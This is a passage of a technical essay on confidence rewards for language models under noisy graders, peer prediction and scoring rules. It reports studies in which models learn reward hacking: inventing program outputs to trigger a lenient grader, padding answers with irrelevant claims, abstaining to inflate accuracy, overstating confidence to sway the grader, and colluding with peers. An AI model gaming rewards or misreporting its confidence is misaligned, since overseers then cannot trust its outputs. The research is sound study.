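The 95% interval for the lowest value of J runs from −0.06 to 0.25. At 0.25 the formula multiplies differences by four, and at −0.06 it reverses their sign. In biology, J also differs widely between the two models' answers, and one comparison that used the same error rates for both ranked the better model lower with apparent confidence. A developer should therefore measure the error rates on claims from the model being trained, and remeasure them as the model changes.

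The choice of wrong claims for the gold set therefore matters. El Mansouri and colleagues produced theirs by changing numbers in correct mathematical solutions and adding bugs to correct programs. This is easy to do, but a grader may catch inserted errors more easily than the model's own mistakes, which would make the estimate of e0 too low. With 747 examples of each kind, their bound placed the estimates of J for the two mathematics graders only within about 18% and 24% of the true values.

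Developers who need only an average can avoid dividing by J by using prediction-powered inference, which starts from the grader's pass rate on all the claims and subtracts the amount by which the grader overrated the gold sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. But the method doesn't give separate values for e0 and e1, which the three repairs need.

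### What wrong estimates do to the report

Let ê0 and ê1 be the developer's estimates of the grader's error rates, and let Ĵ = 1 − ê0 − ê1. If the program converts the report, the reader sees (m − ê0)/Ĵ. If it squeezes the report, the model's best report is the q that solves ê0 + Ĵq = m, which is the same number. Under the surrogate score, the average corrected mark is also (m − ê0)/Ĵ, which replaces p. So if the estimates are wrong, all three repairs lead to the same wrong number, as long as that number lies between 0 and 1.

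With true rates of 20% and 10%, the best reports are as follows.

| Estimates used | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27% | 55% | 86.5% |
| ê0 = 0.1, ê1 = 0.1 | 21% | 56% | 96% |
| ê0 = 0.2, ê1 = 0.1 (correct) | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| ê0 = 0.3, ê1 = 0.1 | 0% | 42% | 94% |
| ê0 = 0.2, ê1 = 0.2 | 12% | 58% | 100% |

If the developer thinks the grader passes 10% of wrong claims when it really passes 20%, a claim with a 10% chance of being true gets (0.27 − 0.1)/0.8 = 21%. For the least and most likely claims, correcting with this poor estimate is still better than not correcting at all, but for the middle one it is slightly worse.

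Overestimating an error rate instead rewards the model for stating certainty it doesn't have. With ê0 = 0.3, the model scores best by stating 0% for every claim with less than a 14% chance of being true. With ê1 = 0.2, it scores best by stating 100% for every claim with more than an 86% chance. The second case is worse under the surrogate logarithmic score, because the average reward for such a claim grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%. A developer who is unsure of the error rates therefore has good reason to use the Brier score or squeeze the report.

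### Why marks alone do not reveal the error rates

Gold labels are expensive, so it would be useful to infer the grader's error rates from its marks alone. Suppose a grader passes 86.5%, 55% and 27% of the claims in three groups. Each row of the table would produce exactly these pass rates.

| e0 | e1 | Share of true claims in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 86.5%, 55%, 27% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 95%, 50%, 10% |
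| 0.27 | 0.135 | 100%, 47%, 0% |

A million more marks would only make the estimates of the three pass rates more precise. A developer needs gold labels or an extra assumption to choose between the explanations.

A common assumption is that some items, called anchor points, are certain to belong to one class. The grader's verdicts on these items give e0 and e1 directly, as gold labels would. The standard method trains a network to predict the marks, then treats the items with the highest and lowest predicted chance of passing as anchors. In the example, it would choose the last row, because it assumes that the best group contains only true claims and the worst only false ones. A model trained with these rates would state 100% where it should state 95%.

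de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, point out that a poor prediction for a single item can ruin such an estimate. Their method instead selects a set of items with a very high share of one label, subject to a minimum size, and counts the labels in it. This reduces the damage from any one item, but an error remains if even the best set contains some items of the wrong class. Their bound multiplies that contamination by a constant, which for true-or-false marks equals 2/J, so anchors are least reliable with the weakest graders.

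Another assumption is that several graders make independent errors. Liu and Chen show that three are enough. Suppose 70% of claims are true and each of three graders has error rates of 20% and 10%. One grader passes a claim 69% of the time, two given graders both pass it 57.9% of the time, and all three pass it 51.27% of the time. Call these frequencies P1, P2 and P3, and let x and y be the chances that a grader passes a true and a false claim. Then

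x + y = (P3 − P1P2)/(P2 − P1²) = 1.1, and xy = (x + y)P1 − P2 = 0.18.

The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.9 and 0.2, which gives e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.2. The marks don't show which number belongs to the true claims, because a world with "true" and "false" swapped would produce the same frequencies. Liu and Chen settle this using knowledge of whether more than half of the claims are true. A developer who is confident that the graders are better than chance can use that instead.

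The method depends heavily on the graders making independent errors. If the three graders were copies of one model and made identical errors, all three frequencies would be 69%, and the formulas would give x = 1 and y = 0, the values for a perfect grader. Language models' errors fall somewhere between independent and identical. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Shared mistakes make the estimated error rates too low, which leaves the stated confidence partly uncorrected.

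### Methods that need no error rates

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the error rates, for graders whose rejections are reliable but whose passes mean only that they found nothing wrong. It trains only on the rejected answers, making them less likely. This can't teach a model how confident to be, because the Brier score for a rejected claim with stated confidence q is always −q², which is highest when the model reports 0%.

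*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) introduced peer loss, a method for training classifiers that also doesn't require knowing the error rates. Used as a reward, peer loss gives the model the usual score for its report on a claim, minus the score from pairing its report on a second random claim with the mark on a third. The subtracted score measures how well the model would do if its reports were unrelated to the marks.

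Let D(q) = S(q, 1) − S(q, 0), and let p̄ be the overall share of true claims. Averaged over many claims, the peer reward is J times the average of (p − p̄)·D(q). The false-positive rate no longer appears as a separate term, and J only changes the size of the reward. If J is positive, a model trained on faulty marks has the same best policy as one trained on perfect marks. Liu and Guo prove that, under mild conditions, this approach produces an optimal or near-optimal classifier.

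However, a model following that policy doesn't report its confidence honestly. Under the Brier score, D(q) is 2q − 1, so the reward is highest at 100% confidence for every claim with p above p̄ and at 0% for every claim below it. If 70% of a model's claims are true, it maximizes its reward by reporting 100% for a claim with a 71% chance of being true and 0% for one with a 69% chance. Peer loss removes the need for error rates by cancelling the −q² term of the Brier score, which made moderate confidence worthwhile.

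## Errors the model can predict or cause

A surrogate score corrects every mark with the same two error rates. That works if the grader is equally likely to pass any wrong answer, but fact-checkers pass some kinds of wrong answer far more often than others. Suppose a user asks when the Orrin Bridge (an invented example) opened. The model could give answer A, "in 1932", which has a 60% chance of being right, or answer B, "on 14 May 1931", which has a 30% chance. The fact-checker fails 10% of correct answers, whatever their wording. It passes 76% of wrong answers that contain an exact date and 20% of other wrong answers.

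| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true, p | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability of being marked true, m | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Joint reward with a perfect grader | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Joint reward with this grader | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Best report after correcting with e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1 | 60% | 86% |
| Joint reward after the same correction | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The joint reward is one point for a pass plus the Brier score, as in RLCR. The table shows the highest average reward each answer can earn. With a perfect grader, A earns four times as much as B. With this grader B earns more, so training leads the model to choose B, which is probably wrong, and to state 80% confidence in it. The correction assumes that only 20% of wrong answers pass, so it converts B's 80% pass rate into an 86% chance of being true. This makes the overconfidence worse and increases B's lead over A.

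Youden's index J is 0.70 for answers without an exact date and 0.14 for answers with one. Both values are positive, so within each kind, the answer more likely to be true gets a higher reward on average. But the reward can favor the answer less likely to be true when the model compares answers of different kinds, which it does whenever it decides how to phrase something.

### Error rates that go out of date

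The developer might get no warning from a gold sample. If one wrong answer in fifty contains an exact date, the checker's average false-positive rate is 21%. Training then makes dated answers more common because they receive more reward. Once 80% of the model's wrong answers contain an exact date, the average is 65%, even though the checker hasn't changed.

Measuring the average error rates again doesn't solve the problem. With the new rates, the formula converts answer B's pass rate into a 61% chance of being true and answer A's into a negative number, which the program would raise to 0%. Using separate error rates for dated answers would give the right report for both, but the developer would first have to discover that dates affect the grading. With a J of 0.14, the corrected rewards for a pass and a fail would also be seven times as far apart as under a perfect grader.

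Real graders' error rates change with the answers they mark. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a grader without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also marked 49% of correct answers wrong on the hardest quarter of the problems, and under 1% on the easiest quarter. In another study, researchers trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited, the share that the model had not met grew from 39% to 65% as training went on. Gupta and Joshi also report that a correction for known error rates failed when the wrong labels were the model's own typical mistakes, even though the experimenters supplied the true rates.

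Average error rates may still be good enough when the answers are fixed. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) studied how grading errors affect the choice between methods of calculating a model's confidence. The experimenters shuffled the graders' scores among answers that came from the same model and dataset and had the same human label. This moved the errors to other answers but kept the error rates the same, and the choice on the pooled data never changed. However, no model was training on those scores, so none could learn to write the answers that the graders overrated.

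### What training does with a predictable error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built graders with known weaknesses and used them to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, a task that a program can mark perfectly, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the faulty reward. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with an error-free grader.

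One faulty grader also passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% after training with the error-free grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" grader and 0.6% with the "python" grader. The "python" grader did more damage because the model learned to write a short program and then make up its output, whereas a model that opens with "Certainly!" can still do the sum properly. In one example, the model trained with the "python" grader gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

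Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes with two measurements taken at the start of training: how often the model writes the trigger phrase, and whether answers containing it are more or less accurate than the model's other answers. Common phrases associated with less accurate answers led to collapse, while phrases associated with more accurate answers made accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases associated with less accurate answers mostly disappeared, because correct answers without them received more reward.

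The grader's starting error rate was a poor predictor of the model's final accuracy. A grader that accepted any answer close enough to the right one was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. Accepting only overestimates, or only underestimates, halved the range of accepted errors. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the reward now pushed every answer in one direction.

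Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When a grader rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

The models in these experiments did not state their confidence. If they had been trained with a confidence reward, and every answer with the trigger phrase passed, m would be 1 and the best report would be 100%. The model trained with the "python" grader would then report 100% confidence in answers that are almost always wrong, and its calibration error measured against the grader's marks would be zero.

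Models don't always learn to exploit errors in ordinary graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests passed some wrong programs. Those errors inflated the reward but did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on other problems was unaffected. In another study, a language-model judge tended to pass any answer that began like a chain of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

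### Rewards for factual answers

The checkers used for biographies and other long answers test whether each claim is true, but usually not whether it answers the question, so a model can exploit them without stating anything false. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness while reproducing five published methods for making models more factual. Because the original papers had used different models, data and judges, Amatya and colleagues also trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of the five methods and tested the results on biographies, other requests for facts and two sets of short questions.

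None of the methods was significantly better overall than the untrained model, but two scored significantly higher on biographies after the experimenters removed irrelevant claims. One gained 0.017 on a combined measure of precision and coverage. The other's gain was an artifact, since its biographies were about three words long.

One of the five methods, FactGRPO, gives a reward of S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that web searches support. A separate bonus for relevance adds at most 0.1. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the bonus wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil. The answer earned 0.93 out of 1. Adding the bonus in a second run made no measurable difference.

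After the second run, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. This doesn't show that the reward caused them, because the other methods that write long answers had such claims in up to 46% of their biographies, and the untrained model wrote more of them per biography (about 1.4, against 1.1 for FactGRPO). The reward gives credit for irrelevant claims, but these training runs were too short to show how many a model would learn to add.

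A reward for confidence would strengthen this incentive, even with a perfect grader. Under the joint reward, a claim with a 99% chance of being true earns 0.98 on average, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. If the program averages over claims, a model can raise its reward by adding a near-certain claim, such as that garden designers consider the soil. This would probably improve its overall calibration too, without changing its confidence in the claims about Suarez.

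A second method, KnowRL, illustrates how a model's score can rise because it answers fewer questions. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being correct, an attempt earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining is better whenever p is below two thirds. Amatya and colleagues used 500 questions from SimpleQA to compare KnowRL's released model with the model it started from.

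| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on the questions attempted | 2.00% | 5.71% |

Declining to answer may well be right when a model knows almost none of the answers. But the published measure counts only attempted questions, so it nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the methods than the headline result suggests. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and updated only a small set of added parameters. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount. The result also depended on the checker. When the checker used Wikipedia articles instead of web searches as evidence, the measured precision of the models that gave long answers fell by about 20 points, and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained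 model to significantly above it.

### When the confidence changes the mark

In all of these cases, the model influences the mark through its choice of answer. If the grader also sees the stated confidence, the model can influence the mark through that number too. The standard argument for proper scoring rules assumes this doesn't happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can affect the event.

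*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every language-model judge it tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers with phrases expressing certainty or doubt, especially doubt. Those judges are now old, but a newer experiment suggests that tools don't make a judge immune to irrelevant cues. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge could inspect a database to check whether an AI agent had moved 200 rows correctly. It confirmed that all 200 were there, but it had also received a false note, supposedly from an expert, saying the work had failed, and it failed the run with a score of 0.70. Without the note, the judge gave 0.99.

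Suppose a grader passes an answer with probability 0.6 + 0.2q, where q is the stated confidence. It passes 60% of answers stated with 0% confidence and 80% of those stated with 100%. Only a report of q = 0.75 matches the pass rate it produces (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75), and neither reward favours that report.

| Stated confidence q | Chance of passing m | Average Brier score | Average joint reward |
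|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.750 | −0.188 | 0.563 |
| 0.83 | 0.767 | −0.183 | 0.583 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | −0.200 | 0.600 |

If the model states confidence q and the grader passes the answer with probability m, the average Brier score is −(q − m)² − m(1 − m). The model normally can't affect the second term, but here stating a higher confidence raises m. An answer that is more certain to pass is easier to predict, so a small exaggeration improves the score. With m = 0.6 + 0.2q, the average score is −0.6q² + q − 0.6, which is highest at q = 0.83. The joint reward adds a point for each pass, so its average is 1.2q − 0.6q², which is highest at q = 1. The model would therefore state 100% confidence in an answer that passes 80% of the time, regardless of how likely the answer is to be true.

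Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study in general how to score forecasts that can affect the outcome. They call a report a fixed point if it equals what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one fixed point exists and some other report scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown in a simpler model that proper scores can reward a forecaster for manipulating the outcome.

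For the Brier score and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the gap between the best report, q, and the resulting probability is at most c × |q − ½|, where c is how strongly the report affects the outcome. In the example, c is 0.2 and the gap is exactly 0.2 × 0.33, or 0.067. The formula implies that a report of 50% would be accurate and that exaggeration grows as the report approaches 0% or 100%. Under the joint reward, the gap is c × q, so the model always overstates its confidence, even in answers that will probably fail.

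For true-or-false questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules under which the highest-scoring report is as close to a fixed point as one likes. No proper scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. The true-or-false rules also have to punish the same misreport exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might hardly learn to be accurate where the penalties are small.

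They also describe a simpler approach, which is to hold the chance of the outcome fixed while choosing the report. If the model first reports 50% confidence, the grader in the example passes 70% of its answers. The best report against a fixed 70% is 70%, which raises the pass rate to 74%. The next rounds give 74.8% and 74.96%, and the process settles at 75%. In ordinary GRPO training, the grader marks each sampled answer together with its confidence, so the rewards include the effect of the confidence on the mark. A program could instead get one mark for an answer and score all the sampled confidences against it.

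Deleting the confidence before the grader sees the answer is even easier. The mark then can't depend on q, so the best report is again m, the chance that the answer will pass. But the wording of the answer can still influence the grader. A model might learn to leave out "probably" because the grader marks it down, while still giving an accurate number that the grader never sees.

### Rewarding the report separately

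In December 2025 OpenAI described a method called confessions. After answering, the model writes a report on whether its answer followed its instructions. The reward for this report depends on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

The same separation would help with stated confidence. If passes count only towards the answer and the Brier score counts only towards the stated confidence, the model in the last example does best to state 83% rather than 100%. If the grader also marks the answer before the model states its confidence, the remaining exaggeration disappears. Separate rewards also remove the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, because the Brier score no longer counts towards the answer.

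But separation doesn't change which answers pass. On the question about the bridge, a model rewarded only for passing would still choose answer B, which passes 80% of the time, over answer A, which passes 62%. Its best separate confidence report on B would still be 80%. A judge also has to decide whether a confession is honest, and the model does best to write whatever that judge is likely to accept.

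### Graders that give probabilities

A grader could show its uncertainty by giving a probability instead of a verdict. The model's best report is then the number it expects the grader to give, as with LoVeC's ratings from 0 to 10.

Suppose 70% of claims of a certain type are true, and the grader can't distinguish them from the false ones, so it assigns each claim a probability of 0.7. The grader is then perfectly calibrated on that type. Suppose also that the model can identify the false claims. The table shows the model's average Brier score for two ways of reporting confidence.

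| Report | Scored against the truth | Scored against the grader's 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every claim | −0.21 | 0 |
| 100% for true claims, 0% for false ones | 0 | −0.21 |

The grader's probabilities exactly reverse the incentive. A model that uses what it knows loses 0.21 per claim, so training would teach it to write 70% beside claims it could have identified as false. Drawing a random true-or-false mark with a 70% chance of "true" doesn't help, because the best report against such marks is also 70%. The grader would then pass 70% of false claims and fail 30% of true ones, so J is zero within this type of claim. The model's knowledge improves its score only if it helps predict the grader's output.

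Still, a good probabilistic judge can be a useful source of rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, had more success with one than Amatya and colleagues had with the five factuality methods, though on mathematics problems, which are easier to mark. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a solution, without the reference answer, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. To reduce bias, the program asks the judge twice, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and averages the results. It then adjusts the average with two numbers that were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and stayed fixed throughout training.

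Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 problems for 100 steps, using the judge's probability as the reward. They compared this with training the same model on rewards from an ordinary judge built on the same underlying network, rewards from an answer key, and random rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems | Judge's calibration error during training |
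|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | |

The calibration errors were measured on 25,600 answers the model wrote during each run, checked against the answer key. The average probability from FuturixAI's judge stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps. If the model had found a way to fool the judge, that average should have risen above the accuracy. The judge also gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 96% of the time.

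Results were worse on difficult problems. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the model only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong, and added partial credit for the steps before the first error. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The two fitted numbers came from problems of mixed difficulty and did not suit a set in which most answers were wrong. The trained model reached 74.1% on the test problems, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same hard problems with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. If the model had stated its confidence and been rewarded using a Brier score against this judge, it would have learned to state an average confidence of 28% in such answers.

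Each result comes from one run with a small model, and 100 steps may be too few to reveal hacking. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, experimenters deliberately gave judges eight biases, and models in training took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them. FuturixAI's judge also has weak spots that a model might find in a longer run. When it gave other models' programming answers more than a 90% chance of being correct, only 74% of them were. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the two numbers with about a hundred labels wherever the judge is overconfident. This reduced the calibration error on the programming answers from 0.142 to 0.090, but they have not yet tried it on the hard mathematics problems.

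## Scoring a report against other models' reports

Peer prediction uses a formula to score each participant's report on an item against other participants' reports on the same item. It doesn't need a separate grader, or the gold labels that the corrections described so far use to measure how often a grader errs. Economists developed the method for product ratings and reviews, where the right answer may never be known. If it worked for language models, a developer could reward honest reports on any claim that several models can judge.

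### Paying a report for what it predicts

The simplest rule would pay participants for agreeing, but this can punish honesty, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A buyer who dislikes the product learns that it is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If her pay depended on matching the next report, she would expect to earn more by saying she liked it.

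Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a forecast. The system uses the probabilities above to calculate that the next buyer has a 71% chance of liking the product after a favourable report and a 54% chance after an unfavourable one. It then scores this forecast against the next buyer's report, using a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the disappointed buyer averages −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she claims to have liked the product. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she must trust that the system's arithmetic is right and that the next buyer will be honest.

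Suppose two models judge a long series of claims, and each privately sees "true" for 70% of them. When one model sees "true", the other also sees "true" with probability 0.8. When one sees "false", the other sees "true" with probability 0.467. The table gives a model's average logarithmic score if the other model reports honestly.

| What the model sees | It reports "true" | It reports "false" |
|---|---|---|
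| "True" | −0.50 | −0.74 |
| "False" | −0.96 | −0.69 |

Honest reporting scores better in both rows and averages −0.56 over all claims, while always saying "true" would average −0.64. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither model can gain by changing its behaviour while the other stays honest.

But if both models always say "true", the system always forecasts an 80% chance that the other model will say "true", and it always does. Each model then scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, without reading the claims. A model that switched to "false" would score ln 0.467, or −0.76, so always saying "true" is also an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honesty. *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) describes this as a general weakness of the original method. Liu and Chen's later paper on surrogate scores mentions experiments in which dishonest equilibria emerged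 more often than the honest one.

The original method also requires the developer to know the 0.8 and the 0.467 beforehand. For language models, the developer would have to estimate how honest reports correlate before having any way to obtain them.

### Subtracting agreement on different claims

Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed both problems in 2013 with a method that uses many similar items. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) credits their method as the start of multi-task peer prediction. A model earns a point if it agrees with its peer on a shared claim, and loses a point if its verdict on a second claim matches the peer's verdict on a third. The penalty cancels the agreement that two models would reach without looking at the same claim.

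In the example, honest models both say "true" on 56% of shared claims and both say "false" on 16%, so they agree 72% of the time. When they judge different claims, they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The score is the difference, 0.14.

| What both models do | Agreement, same claim | Agreement, different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Always say "true" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
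| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Answer by a visible feature of half the claims | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Constant answers no longer pay, and the developer doesn't need to know any probabilities. Reversed answers earn exactly as much as honest ones.

The last row shows a more serious problem. If half of the claims contain a number, both models can say "true" to those and "false" to the rest. They then earn more than three times the honest score, even if numbers have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. A model that judged the claims honestly against such a peer would earn 0 on average, so the scoring would not reward it for honesty.

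*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) lists two assumptions that multi-task methods always need. First, the items must be independent and similar, with the same statistical relation between judgments and truth on each. Second, once the truth about an item is fixed, one participant's private information must not reveal anything more about another's. A visible feature violates the second assumption because both models can see it. Liu and colleagues state that if participants have such "side information", no mechanism can ensure honest predictions without access to the truth.

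A developer who knows the feature can remove its influence by comparing only claims that share it. If all three claims contain a number, models that judge claims by whether they contain one also agree on the different claims, so their score falls to 0. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea for written reviews. A language model predicts one review from another, and a reviewer gets credit only for how much the review improves the prediction beyond what a synopsis of the reviewed work allows. For machine-learning papers, human reviews scored higher than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Subtracting the synopsis's contribution increased the penalty for reviews written by models.

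This works only for shortcuts the developer has thought of. A model in training could learn to base its reports on a claim's topic, its length or whether it mentions a famous name. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of peer grading that found an equilibrium in which everyone uses a low-effort shortcut and nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

### The determinant-based score

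Yuqing Kong found a way to reward shared information with a stronger guarantee, described in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). For two models giving true-or-false reports, the program puts the frequencies of the four combinations in a 2 × 2 table and calculates its determinant. This is the share of claims where both say "true" times the share where both say "false", minus the product of the two shares where they disagree. For the honest models it is

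0.56 × 0.16 − 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.07,

which is half of the multi-task score. The program splits the claims into two sets, calculates a determinant for each and pays the product. In large batches, honest models therefore earn about 0.07², or 0.0049.

Kong calls the method "dominantly truthful". *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines this to mean that an honest report has the highest expected payment whatever the other participants do, and pays strictly more than an uninformative report if the others are honest. This condition is stronger than equilibrium, which covers only the case where the others are honest.

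The guarantee holds because a model's policy multiplies the expected determinant by the same factor whatever policy its peer follows. That factor is s − t, where s is the probability that the model reports "true" when it sees "true", and t is the probability that it reports "true" when it sees "false". The payment is a product of two determinants, so the policy multiplies the expected payment by (s − t)². An honest model has s = 1 and t = 0, so the factor is 1. A model that always gives the same answer has s = t and earns nothing. A model that reverses its answer on a random tenth of the claims has s = 0.9 and t = 0.1, so it earns 64% of the honest payment on average.

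Always reporting the opposite gives s = 0 and t = 1, and (0 − 1)² is also 1. Relabelling "true" as "false" therefore does not lower the score, even if the peer stays honest. The definition permits this tie because a reversed report is still informative, since anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. To tell the two policies apart, a developer would need a few gold labels or good reason to believe that the models are right more often than wrong.

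Models can exploit this score too by using the visible feature. If both base their answers on it, the determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.25, and they score almost 13 times what they would by reporting honestly. The proof compares only policies that depend on the model's private verdict, so it doesn't cover a policy that ignores the verdict and uses the feature.

Kong's method needs twice as many claims as there are possible answers, so four are enough for true-or-false reports. By contrast, *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures* notes that no fixed number of claims gives an exactly unbiased estimate of Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much two reports have in common. With only four claims, though, the reward from Kong's method is very noisy. If the program uses counts, honest models in the example receive an average reward of 0.02 with a standard deviation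 of 0.22, and the reward is exactly zero for about 95% of batches. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) considers, among other questions, how quickly the variance falls with more claims.

### Eliciting a probability

So far the participants have reported only verdicts. To elicit confidence, Liu and colleagues treat a peer's report as a mark from an error-prone grader. At least three participants state the probability that each claim is true. To score one of them, the program picks another at random and marks the claim "true" with the probability that peer stated. It estimates the error rates of such marks from how often two peers' marks agree and how often three do, using the same equations as for three independent graders. It then applies the surrogate score, which on average equals the score a perfect grader would give.

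Suppose 70% of the claims in the running example are true and the two models make independent errors. The agreement rates then imply that about 87% of true claims and 30% of false ones look true to each model. An honest model should therefore report 87% confidence in a claim that looks true and 30% in one that looks false. A mark drawn from these confidences has a false-positive rate of 0.47 and a false-negative rate of 0.20, so J is only 0.33. Without a correction, the best report for a claim that looks true would be 76%. The surrogate score brings it back to 87%, but the rewards for a pass and a fail are three times as far apart as with a perfect grader.

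Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is each participant's best strategy whatever the peers do, as long as the peers' average report still carries information about the truth. The proof requires enough participants and claims, and each participant must use the same strategy on every claim. As with the other multi-task methods, errors must also be independent.

Proxy scoring rules, which Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, skip the error rates. The program combines the peers' forecasts into one probability, y, and scores the report against it as if y were the outcome. Under the Brier score, the average reward is

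−(q − average of y)² − variance of y,

so the best report is the average value of y that the model expects. This equals p, the probability that the claim is true, only if the combined forecast is unbiased given what the model knows. In the example, a model that sees "true" expects its peer to state 76% on average, while the claim is true with a probability of 87%. A plain average of peers' forecasts would therefore teach the model to be underconfident. Witkowski and colleagues recommend "extremizing" the average, which means moving it away from 50%. That helps when the group leans the right way but makes things worse when it leans the wrong way.

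Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 14 datasets of human forecasts. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting contests. Three came from a similar competition, and seven came from MIT studies with questions about subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. They calculated each person's score from the other forecasters' reports and compared it with that person's real accuracy.

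| Method | Datasets with a correlation above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Surrogate score against peers | 9 of 14 |
| Proxy score | at most 6 |
| Determinant-based score | at most 2 |
| Correlated agreement (an extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's method) | 0 |

The counts are for the Brier and logarithmic scores. The last two methods were at a disadvantage because they accept only verdicts, so the experimenters had to convert the probabilities into verdicts.

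Wang and colleagues then used such scores on the same datasets to find good forecasters without knowing any outcomes. They averaged only the forecasts of the top tenth of participants, or of the top ten people in small groups. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better and always saying 50% gives 0.5, the average error was 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.29 when everyone's forecasts were included. On one MIT dataset, where the majority was right on only 62% of the questions, selection raised the error from 0.47 to between 0.52 and 0.54, which is worse than always saying 50%.

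These results show that peer-based scores can measure accuracy fairly well when forecasters aren't trying to raise them. The scores were calculated after the forecasts were in, so nobody had adapted their answers to score higher. A model trained on the scores would have many chances to adapt its answers this way.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to whole answers. Several models, the participants, answer a question, and another language model, the expert, estimates how probable each answer is. Participant s earns

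log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ),

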